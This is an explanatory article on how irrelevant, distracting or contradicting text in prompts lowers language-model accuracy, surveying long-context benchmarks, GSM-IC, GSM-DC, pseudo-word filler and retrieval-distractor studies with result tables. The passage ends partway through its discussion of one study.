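# How irrelevant text in prompts lowers language model performance, and how LongBench and other long-context benchmarks measure it

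## Prompts, context windows and information density

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, one small piece at a time. The text it is given is the prompt, which contains a question or instruction and usually some further material, called context, such as documents, search results or the earlier part of a conversation. Context often supplies facts that the model lacks. But a model can answer a question correctly when given only the useful passage, and get it wrong when the same passage is surrounded by irrelevant pages. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy in several ways, including with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) such as LongBench, a collection of tasks over long documents. The causes of the loss, and how much of it remains in current models, are less settled.

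Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters to a token, or 75 words to 100 tokens. The rule is rough because models divide the same text differently, and a space before a word can change the token.

The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model accepts at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, this includes the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, documents, images, tool definitions, tool results and the answer the model is writing. If the input alone is too long, the user gets an error instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four models in its latest line-up,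 from Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input may take up 922,000. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. The size of the window doesn't show how well the model will answer when the window is nearly full.

A language model draws on its context through a mechanism called attention. For each position in the prompt, the model assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write the output of a single head as this weighted sum in *The Intrusion Pathway*. The weights for each position add up to one, so weight on a useless token leaves less for the others. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last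 position in the prompt, which weighs everything before it. The number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs.

### Why prompts fill up with text that does not help

Outside of tests, prompts usually contain more than a question and the one passage that answers it. Many systems run a search first and paste the results into the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, but a close match may not answer it, so builders include several. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a test on collections of writing by a single author, the system that found the most evidence retrieved 88.7% of it, but only 15.7% of the material it delivered was evidence. Retrieval systems in this test often returned passages that resembled the evidence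 in theme and style but were not evidence.

Tool results are another source of irrelevant text in the context of agents, which are models that call tools, such as a file viewer or a web search, in a loop until they finish a task. Each result goes into the context for the next step, and agents often open a whole file to find a few lines. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results made up the largest share of the accumulated context in sessions with real users on systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted a line of output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens that tools returned and never used 36% of the outputs.

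The count is strict because it treats a file as unused even when an agent opened it and correctly set it aside. It also comes from benchmark runs, whose average lengths ranged from 19,000 to 62,000 tokens. Sessions in two public collections from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex average 99,000 and 140,000 tokens, but the records omit the text of the tool results, so Park and colleagues could not repeat the count on them.

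Some irrelevant text in a prompt was once useful but has gone out of date. *StateTape* (2026) examines a coding agent's context just before 403 edits and finds that the edits did not need 73.4% of the tokens. Most of these (72.3%) were stale, meaning that the agent's own later changes had made them false. Between the first edit and the thirtieth, the context grew from 5,900 to 28,600 tokens, and the unneeded part grew about fivefold.

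Conversations also lengthen prompts, because each new message normally goes to the model with all the previous turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses the term "context pollution" for a model's tendency to rely too heavily on its own earlier replies, so that a mistake in one turn spreads to later ones. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 100-turn dialogues, the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% over the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth. Accuracy stayed high when the models received a verified summary of the current state instead of the history. The clutter of old turns may not explain the whole gap, because a verified summary presumably also removes the models' earlier errors.

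### Evidence and information density

All this suggests that, in general, accuracy falls as the share of useful information in the prompt falls. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made a similar claim in *LongLLMLingua*, a paper on prompt compression, which shortens prompts by removing the parts that seem least useful. They wrote that performance "hinges on the density and position of key information".

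Testing it requires a definition of "useful". Evidence is the part of the context that a model needs to work out the right answer. Information density is the share of the prompt's tokens that are evidence:

density = evidence tokens ÷ all tokens in the prompt

Suppose that one passage of 100 tokens answers a question, and that the context holds 20 passages of that size. The context is then 2,000 tokens long and the density is 5%. With 100 such passages the context is 10,000 tokens long and the density is 1%. (The question itself adds a few tokens, which hardly matter here.)

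Densities like these are common. *LongForge* (2026) applies a related measure to 1,000 samples from each of seven datasets of long-context questions. Only 12.1% of document chunks yielded any evidence, and only 2.5% did in the dataset with the longest documents. Since a chunk that yields evidence usually contains other text too, the density in tokens must be even lower. The amount of evidence barely grew as the documents got longer, so density tends to fall with length.

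That is awkward for anyone who wants to know what density does by itself. Say that a model answers correctly with 20 passages and fails with 100. Several things changed between the two prompts:

| | 20 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Whole context | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Information density | 5% | 1% |
| Passages without the answer | 19 | 99 |
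| Tokens between evidence and question, if the evidence comes first | 1,900 | 9,900 |

Moving the evidence does little to show why accuracy drops when passages are added. If the evidence comes last, it stays the same distance from the question but gets farther from the start of the prompt. If it is in the middle, it gets farther from both. With 99 other passages, there is also a better chance that one of them looks like an answer. Any of these changes could cause the drop.

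Length and density are especially hard to separate. If the amount of evidence stays fixed, a longer prompt is always less dense. To change the density at a constant length, an experimenter has to add or remove evidence, for example by repeating the key passage, and that may change how hard the question is.

In a small experiment reported in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) kept a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer to each question and put unrelated segments in front of it until the context reached 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They present this as a way to isolate the effect of length, but it could equally be described as a test of density, which fell from 100% to 12.5%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where a single passage holds the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than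 one document, it fell from 57.5% to 30.5%.

Dhara and Sheth also offer a simple model of why density might matter. If attention fell evenly on all tokens, the share reaching the evidence would equal the density, and accuracy on a question that takes *k* successful selections of evidence would be proportional to the density raised to the power *k*. The model correctly predicts that multi-step questions suffer more, but it greatly overestimates the losses. An eightfold drop in density would cut accuracy to an eighth for one step and to a sixty-fourth for two, whereas GPT-4.1 lost about a tenth of its accuracy on SQuAD and a little under half on HotpotQA. Attention evidently picks out evidence much better than it would if spread evenly.

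Shortening a prompt, like lengthening it, can lower a model's performance. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested two ways of cutting prompts to a quarter of their length on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters simple facts through the text of books. Cutting out the middle regardless of content lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.72 to 0.28, mostly because it removed the facts along with the irrelevant text. When only irrelevant text was removed, Opus 4.7 scored 0.73, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.20 to 0.28. The denser prompt therefore helped Haiku somewhat and Opus hardly at all, although Opus still had room to improve.

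Researchers can also separate the causes by varying them independently. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a design that combines four context lengths (4,000 to 32,000 tokens), ten positions for the evidence, four degrees of similarity between the evidence and the surrounding text, and four types of reasoning. Each combination has five prompts, for a total of 3,200. This allows comparisons between prompts of the same length that differ only in the position of the evidence or in the text around it.

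Density also doesn't measure whether the evidence is complete. A prompt that contains only one of two necessary facts has a density of 100% but is not enough to answer the question. In the *AuthTrace* experiments, larger packs of retrieved text led to more correct answers even though a smaller share of each pack was evidence, so denser is not always better. Evidence was also incomplete for the coding agents in *StateTape*, where 58.5% of the tokens that an edit required were missing from the context when the agent made it.

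*Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (2025) uses "information density" to mean the number of connections the model has to recover from a sample. Scores fall as this number rises because more connections make the task harder. This result does not contradict the claim about prompts, which concerns a different quantity.

### Five kinds of context

Information density measures how much of a prompt is evidence, but not what kind of text the rest is. Kukreja and colleagues divide context into the five kinds commonly used in the literature and illustrate each with the same query, "The capital of Germany is ____". They measured how placing a sentence of each kind before the query changed the model's logit for "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

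| Kind of context | Change in the logit for "Berlin" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer ("golden") | +4.8 | Germany's capital city is Berlin. |
| Contradicts the answer ("counterfactual") | −2.6 | The capital of Germany is Munich. |
| Related | +1.8 | The capital of France is Paris. |
| Irrelevant | −1.1 | Computers are useful. |
| Random | −0.2 | Calculator. |

These effects come from very short additions to a single query, so their exact sizes should not carry much weight, and their signs are more interesting. The remark about computers lowers the score of the correct capital even though it names no other capital, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The sentence about France raises the score, apparently because it works as an example of the kind of answer the query calls for. But a related passage in a longer prompt can do harm by supplying a plausible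 wrong name.

Papers differ in how they label the last three kinds. Arjmandi, like Dhara and Sheth, uses "distractor" for any text that is not evidence. The word is more useful if it means only a passage that resembles the evidence or the question but does not give the answer. Irrelevant text has no bearing on the question, and filler is text added only to make a prompt longer. The stale records in a coding agent's context fit best under the contradicting kind, because they describe an earlier version of a file.

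### Needles, haystacks and effective length

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one known sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text, then asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Repeating the test at many lengths and depths shows where in the prompt the model misses the needle and at what length the misses begin.

Tests like these gave rise to the phrase "context rot", which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the number of tokens in the context window increases. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual rather than sudden, and steeper in some models than in others.

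Scores fall gradually as inputs get longer, so testers have to choose a cutoff. The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still scores above a set threshold. If the threshold is 80% and a model scores 95% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 70% at 256,000, its effective context length on this test is 128,000 tokens, the longest of the three lengths that passes, even if its window holds a million. With a threshold of 90%, it would be 32,000. The task matters at least as much as the threshold. *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* asks models to recover a network of relations from a text, and on this task GPT-4o's errors rose sharply after about 2,000 tokens, although its window holds 128,000.

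## Adding irrelevant text to a question the model can answer

Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy in prompts of only a few dozen words. Short prompts isolate this effect better than long ones, because one extra sentence hardly changes the prompt's length or the position of the evidence. The experimenter takes a question the model can answer, adds text that doesn't change the right answer, and asks again.

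### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), a benchmark built by adding irrelevant text to 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. In one of them, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The modified version adds, just before the question, that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't affect the answer.

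Shi and colleagues generated the extra sentences from templates, varying the topic, the person mentioned and the size of the number. In a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for fairground rides, the added sentence may be on a related topic (someone rides to the bus station every day) or an unrelated one (someone's shoe size). The person in it may be Jeanne's sister or an unrelated person named Ada. The number may be within a factor of ten of those in the problem or far larger. Combining these features gave 58,052 problems, from which they sampled 4,000.

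The tests used code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with four ways of prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model an example problem with a step-by-step solution. The zero-shot version gives no example and only asks the model to think step by step. Least-to-most prompting has the model split the problem into smaller questions first, and program prompting has it write a short Python program, which a computer then runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

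| Prompting method | Original problems | Extra sentence | Extra sentence, with instruction to ignore | Extra sentence, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 64.3 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.6 |

Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered scores by 15 to 29 points. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" recovered about a quarter of the loss for chain of thought and less for the other methods. Self-consistency, which samples 20 solutions and keeps the most common answer, recovered more. Part of that gain was unrelated to irrelevant text, since self-consistency also raised scores on the original problems. When it was used on both the original and the altered problems, the loss for chain of thought shrank from 22.6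 points to 7.9. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could nearly always solve the problem but did not do so reliably.

Added sentences did more harm when they were distractors that resembled the problem than when they were plainly irrelevant. With chain of thought, accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Accuracy was about eight points lower when names in the sentence overlapped with those in the problem, and about four points lower when its numbers were of a similar size. A typical error came from a problem in which Maria's bars of soap cost $8 and last two months each. The added sentence said that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Asked what Maria spends on soap in a year, the model took ten months as the life of a bar, also mixed up months and years, and answered $960 instead of $48.

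Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 original problems a method solved with every one of the added sentences. Chain of thought solved 6% and least-to-most prompting 18%, and even with voting the best result was 45%. This test is strict, because each original problem had about 40 versions in the sample, and a model that got 72% of them right at random would practically never get all 40. Still, the low figures show that most problems had at least one added sentence that led to a wrong answer, which the average of 72% doesn't show.

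The choice of problems exaggerates the harm somewhat. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so the best methods started at around 95% and had almost no room to improve. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky, and any change to the prompt would have undone a few of them. This selection can't explain the gap of almost 18 points between on-topic and off-topic sentences, because both kinds were added to the same problems.

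Stronger models no longer have much trouble with GSM-IC. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on its hardest items, in which the irrelevant sentences are on topic and use overlapping names and similar numbers. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned before answering. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to 100 school problems in five increasing amounts. The small gpt-4o-mini fell below 80% of its starting accuracy, but gemini-2.5-flash did not. Small models are still vulnerable, and more so outside English. On Bangla problems with distractors, *DAGGER* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models that reason at length before answering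 did better, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens.

Reasoning for longer doesn't always help, though. Gema and colleagues also wrote trivial counting questions and padded them with irrelevant numbers. One prompt mentions a board game and a video game, adds a 13% probability that they came from abroad, a 61% probability about who gave them, and a friend's opinion that there are probably no more than 38 games, then asks how many games there are. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, it reached the right answer more than once, but its reasoning then treated the percentages as relevant and it answered 26, which is 13 times 2. Across all the questions, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, while o3's accuracy was steadier. The models tend to use every number in the prompt,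 which works for most exam problems because all the numbers are there for a reason.

### Distractors on a graph

GSM-IC adds one irrelevant sentence at a time, and its templates give little control over how that sentence connects to the rest of the problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, which controls both the number of irrelevant sentences and how they connect to the problem. Each problem begins as a graph of quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. The quantities needed for the answer form the solution path. The program then adds quantities off the path. These may depend on quantities on the path, but nothing on the path depends on them, so the answer doesn't change. Finally, the program turns each relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

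In one example, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The easiest version adds one sentence about the Engineering Campus. The hardest adds more than a dozen sentences about other shops on other campuses, all in the same form as the two needed to answer the question.

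Because the graph contains the solution path, a program can check every step of a model's working. A solution counts towards path accuracy if it uses every quantity it needs and no others. It counts towards step accuracy if all its arithmetic is also correct. The gap between the two scores is the share of solutions that followed the right path but contained a calculation error.

Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, and it fell more on problems with more reasoning steps. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19% and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues model the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors, and their exponent for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. The exponent of 0.49 doesn't fit Grok-3-Beta's scores, because it implies almost four times as many errors with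 15 distractors as with one, whereas the error rate rose from 57% to 81%.

Step accuracy is also stricter than ordinary marking, because a model that calculates an unneeded quantity fails even if it sets that quantity aside and gives the right answer. Accuracy on the final answer alone fell considerably less, so GPT-4.1's step accuracy of 2% doesn't mean that it got 98% of the answers wrong. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 times 4 is 1, so a model has to follow an unfamiliar convention as well as ignore the distractors.

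To test whether training helps, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems and measured step accuracy.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
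| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained them and did not lower accuracy on problems without distractors. Training on light and medium distractors helped less and made the model worse on problems without them, though the reason is unclear from the experiment. On problems longer than any in training, the best model solved 18.6%. Adding a second model that scored each partial solution and steered the search towards the better ones raised this to 24.2%.

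In the same experiments, the model trained without distractors took the right reasoning path on 41.3% of problems with distractors, and got both the path and the arithmetic right on 35.9%. Most of its failures therefore came from not picking out the right quantities (nearly 59% of problems), and the rest from arithmetic errors on the right path (about 5%). Training on problems with distractors reduced these arithmetic errors to between 1% and 2% of problems, so the distractors had apparently disturbed the arithmetic even when the model correctly left them out.

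### Ten thousand tokens of pseudo-words

In GSM-IC and GSM-DC, much of the added text looks like part of the problem. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) instead adds meaningless text, which contains no evidence and no tempting wrong answer. It uses ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, made by randomly combining words from a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words. Each pseudo-word is a random string of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm".

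Each context went in front of questions from four sets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). GPQA supplied 190 questions and the other sets supplied 500 each. Eight models answered them with reasoning switched off or, where that was impossible, at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without context and 20 times with context, twice for each of the ten contexts.

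For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the share of right answers with context, averaged over the ten contexts, minus the share without it. A negative value means that the context hurt. For *n* questions, the usual benchmark comparison reports the average:

average change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

Zhang and colleagues add two measures. Instability ignores the sign of each change, and worst-tail degradation looks only at the tenth of the questions that suffered most:

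instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) ÷ n

worst-tail degradation = −(sum of the *m* lowest values of Δᵢ) ÷ m, where *m* is a tenth of *n*, rounded up

Suppose the changes on four questions are +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. The average change is zero. Instability is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2, or 20 points. The worst tenth of four questions rounds up to one question, so worst-tail degradation is 0.4.

Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero even if the context had no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the context. It might answer correctly in 9 of 20 attempts without the context and 12 of 20 with it, an apparent change of +0.15. These chance differences cancel out in the average change, but instability adds them up regardless of direction, and worst-tail degradation selects the largest drops.

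Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate how large each measure would be from chance alone. They randomly draw one simulated "without context" group and ten simulated "with context" groups, all from the tries without context, then compute the two measures. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average result, the noise floor, from the measured value. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting a noise floor of 10.6 points reduced the worst-tail degradation from 20.6 points to 10.0. As a check, they used half of the tries to choose the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the degradation, and got 12.0 points.

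The table shows the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
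| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The average for gpt-4.1 didn't change, but the questions in its worst tenth lost almost 20 points each. Across the four sets, gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the models running without reasoning. Its average moved by at most 0.9 points, its instability was at most 4.9 and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2. The study's highest instability (13.6, for gemini-3.1-flash-lite) and highest worst-tail degradation (53.2, for Mistral-Large-3) were both on GPQA.

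Adding pseudo-words did change some average scores, raising gemini-3.1-flash-lite's by 8.5 points on GPQA and lowering DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 5.9 points on SimpleQA. A low instability can also mislead if the model already gets almost every question wrong. For example, gpt-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered 3.8% of the questions correctly, so it had few correct answers to lose.

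When gpt-5.4 was asked without context which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel. With pseudo-words before the question, it correctly chose E. On 22 ÷ 2 + 9, the model first wrote 19 both with and without context. Without context, it then worked out the sum and corrected its answer to 20, but with context it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that the context introduced. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors were wrong facts.

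### Which questions change, and when

Irrelevant text affects almost completely different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between the per-question changes of two models was 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's tries in half, the correlation between the halves averaged 0.73, so each model's set of fragile questions is fairly stable and chance doesn't explain the differences between models. Ambiguous wording didn't predict which questions would change. A model's own uncertainty was modestly correlated with the size of the change (0.21), but it didn't predict whether the answer would get better or worse.

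Zhang and colleagues found that random tokens, random web pages and 20 earlier questions with their answers also produced instability in gpt-5.4. The earlier questions produced the most, perhaps because they look most like the task. The fragile questions overlapped only partly between kinds of context, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable instability. Between 10 and 10,000 tokens, worst-tail degradation kept rising for gpt-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens for gpt-5.5. The fragile questions also changed with filler length. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with a short filler therefore poorly predicts which questions will fail with a long one.

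Reasoning before answering removes much of the problem. Raising gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures, though raising it from medium to high didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further. When gpt-4.1 had to think step by step, its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. On SimpleQA it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, presumably because reasoning doesn't help the model retrieve a fact it has failed to recall.

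Training a model to follow instructions can make the effect worse. For open models, Zhang and colleagues avoid sampling noise by reading the probability of the right answer directly from the model. On the older MMLU test, worst-tail degradation was 24.5 points for the base version of gemma-4-12B and 40.7 points for the instruction-trained version, which nevertheless answered many more questions correctly.

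### From a stable average to a robust model

A stable average doesn't show that a model is robust to irrelevant text, since equal gains and losses leave the average unchanged, as in the four-question example. Changes in individual answers don't matter to someone who asks many unrelated questions and cares only about the total number of right answers, if gpt-4.1 gets 78% right with or without the added text. But a developer who checks certain questions without context, and then relies on the answers in a system that adds context, may find that some of them have changed. Such changes also matter for an agent, where one wrong step can cause errors in later steps.

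The two-sided effect also helps reconcile these results with GSM-IC. If an experimenter keeps only questions that the model gets right, this removes the questions that context would have improved and leaves only the losses. In the four-question example, dropping the question that gained 0.4 would change the average from zero to a loss of about 0.13.

Instability may not be specific to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues compare questions with and without added text, but slightly rewording a question might shift results just as much. The effect of adding only ten pseudo-words suggests this, as does earlier research they cite, in which changing a prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. If so, removing irrelevant text would only partly solve the problem. However, their instability score misses some flips, because the effects cancel within Δᵢ when one context helps on a question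 and another hurts.

Models that answer yes-or-no questions about images showed the same mismatch between averages and single answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated Wikipedia passages to such questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, accuracy didn't change, but 7.6% of the answers flipped. They also measured the model's margin, which is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", so a positive margin means "yes". On a benchmark called POPE, the margin with irrelevant text was roughly 0.55 times the original margin, minus 1.05. A weak "yes" with a margin of 1.5 thus becomes a "no" with a margin of −0.2, while a confident "yes" with a margin of 4 drops to 1.15 and stays a "yes". Flips were concentrated among answers with small margins, much as Zhang and colleagues found that uncertain questions changed more. But the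 shift in these small, older models was mostly towards "no", so their errors cancelled out less. In text-only models, Kukreja and colleagues trace part of the interference to a small set of attention heads, which they call intrusion heads.

The newest models show a similar gap between average and reliable performance even without irrelevant text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average probability of giving 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant in a family, was 85.8%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that required seeing something in an image.

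## Passages that resemble the answer but do not contain it

Few real prompts contain pseudo-words. A prompt that a search system assembles is more likely to contain passages that are on the subject of the question but don't answer it. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Wikipedia search results in which the top-ranked passage contained a right answer for only 25% of the questions, and the top ten passages together contained one for 61%.

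Passages that resemble the answer but do not contain it are called distractors. They are easy to confuse with two other kinds of unhelpful text. The question "Who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo?" illustrates the differences.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. |
| Distractor | The ship has changed owners several times. |
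| Contradicting passage | Han Solo won the ship from Jabba the Hutt. |
| Irrelevant text | Version 1.0 of Android came out on 23 September. |

The contradicting passage is invented, and the others paraphrase passages from prompts used by Cuconasu and colleagues. A reader can reject the distractor by checking it against the question, because it names no previous owner. The contradicting passage does name one, so the reader needs another reason to reject it, such as knowing which source is more reliable.

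*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares distractors and contradictions on the same 959 multiple-choice questions. Some of these ask for a US state's minimum wage on a certain date. For a question about California in 2015, the distractor gives the true figure for 2016 and the contradicting passage gives that same figure for 2015, so both point to the same wrong option. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The results cover only questions a model had answered correctly without any context.

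The models switched to the wrong option on 29.3% of these questions when the prompt contained only the distractor, and on 75.4% when it contained only the contradicting passage. Adding a passage with the right answer cut the rate to 0.9% for distractors but only to 21.0% for contradictions. When the prompt contained both the true and the contradicting passage, the models chose the wrong option 38.1% of the time if the false passage came first and 3.9% if the true one did. The models had already learned the right answers, which gave them a basis for rejecting a false passage, so the rates would presumably be higher for facts they hadn't learned.

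When asked directly whether a distractor applied, models recognized that it did not in only 62.4% of cases, and even then they chose the wrong option on 20.3% of the questions. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the wrong choices, but mainly because they declined to answer more often. It also lowered accuracy when the right passage was present.

*MisleadQA* adds misleading passages to a prompt, whereas *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changes one of the passages that a search returned. Turning one passage into a contradiction lowered a model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions, from 35.1% to 22.8%. Negated copies of the evidence lowered accuracy less, apparently because they still mention the right answer.

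### Related and random passages

Cuconasu and colleagues used 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google and 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Every prompt contained the passage that answers the question, plus either distractors, which the search ranked highly but which did not contain the answer, or random passages from anywhere in Wikipedia. The models were small and are now old: Llama 2, MPT and Falcon, with seven billion parameters each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. The table shows Llama 2's percentage accuracy when the passage with the answer came just before the question.

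| Extra passages | Distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 39.7 | 50.3 |
| 6 | 38.8 | 56.8 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 14 points, and adding 17 more lowered it by another five. One random passage lowered its accuracy by eight points, but the loss disappeared as more were added, and with 14 random passages the model scored two points higher than with none. Random passages raised MPT's accuracy by up to eight points and lowered Falcon's. The gain also depended on the position of the evidence. When the evidence came first, farthest from the question, 18 random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%.

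The paper's headline gain of up to 35% comes from a more realistic test, in which the prompt contained search results that might not include the answer. With four search results, adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 points, or 35% of the starting score. Reddit posts (27.9%) and strings of random words (26.3%) raised accuracy more than the random passages did.

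Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model's attention may concentrate on too few tokens when the prompt is short, and that random text spreads it out. They found that adding random passages tripled the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when the weights are more even. They did not consider this explanation definitive.

Llama 2 got only 56% of the questions right when the prompt contained nothing but the passage with the answer, which suggests another explanation. In the Millennium Falcon example, the model answered "Han Solo" when it had only the evidence, and "Lando Calrissian" when two random passages came before the evidence. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the effect to the experiment's prompt and its limit on reply length. The prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if no passage contained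 the answer. It also lacked the formatting that chat models are trained on, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens.

Under the original conditions, Mazuryk and colleagues got nearly the same results as the 2024 study. They then added newer models and the chat formatting, allowed replies of 100 tokens, and removed the five-token request and the NO-RES option. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the evidence is next to the question.

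| Model | Original prompt, evidence only | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Revised prompt, evidence only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
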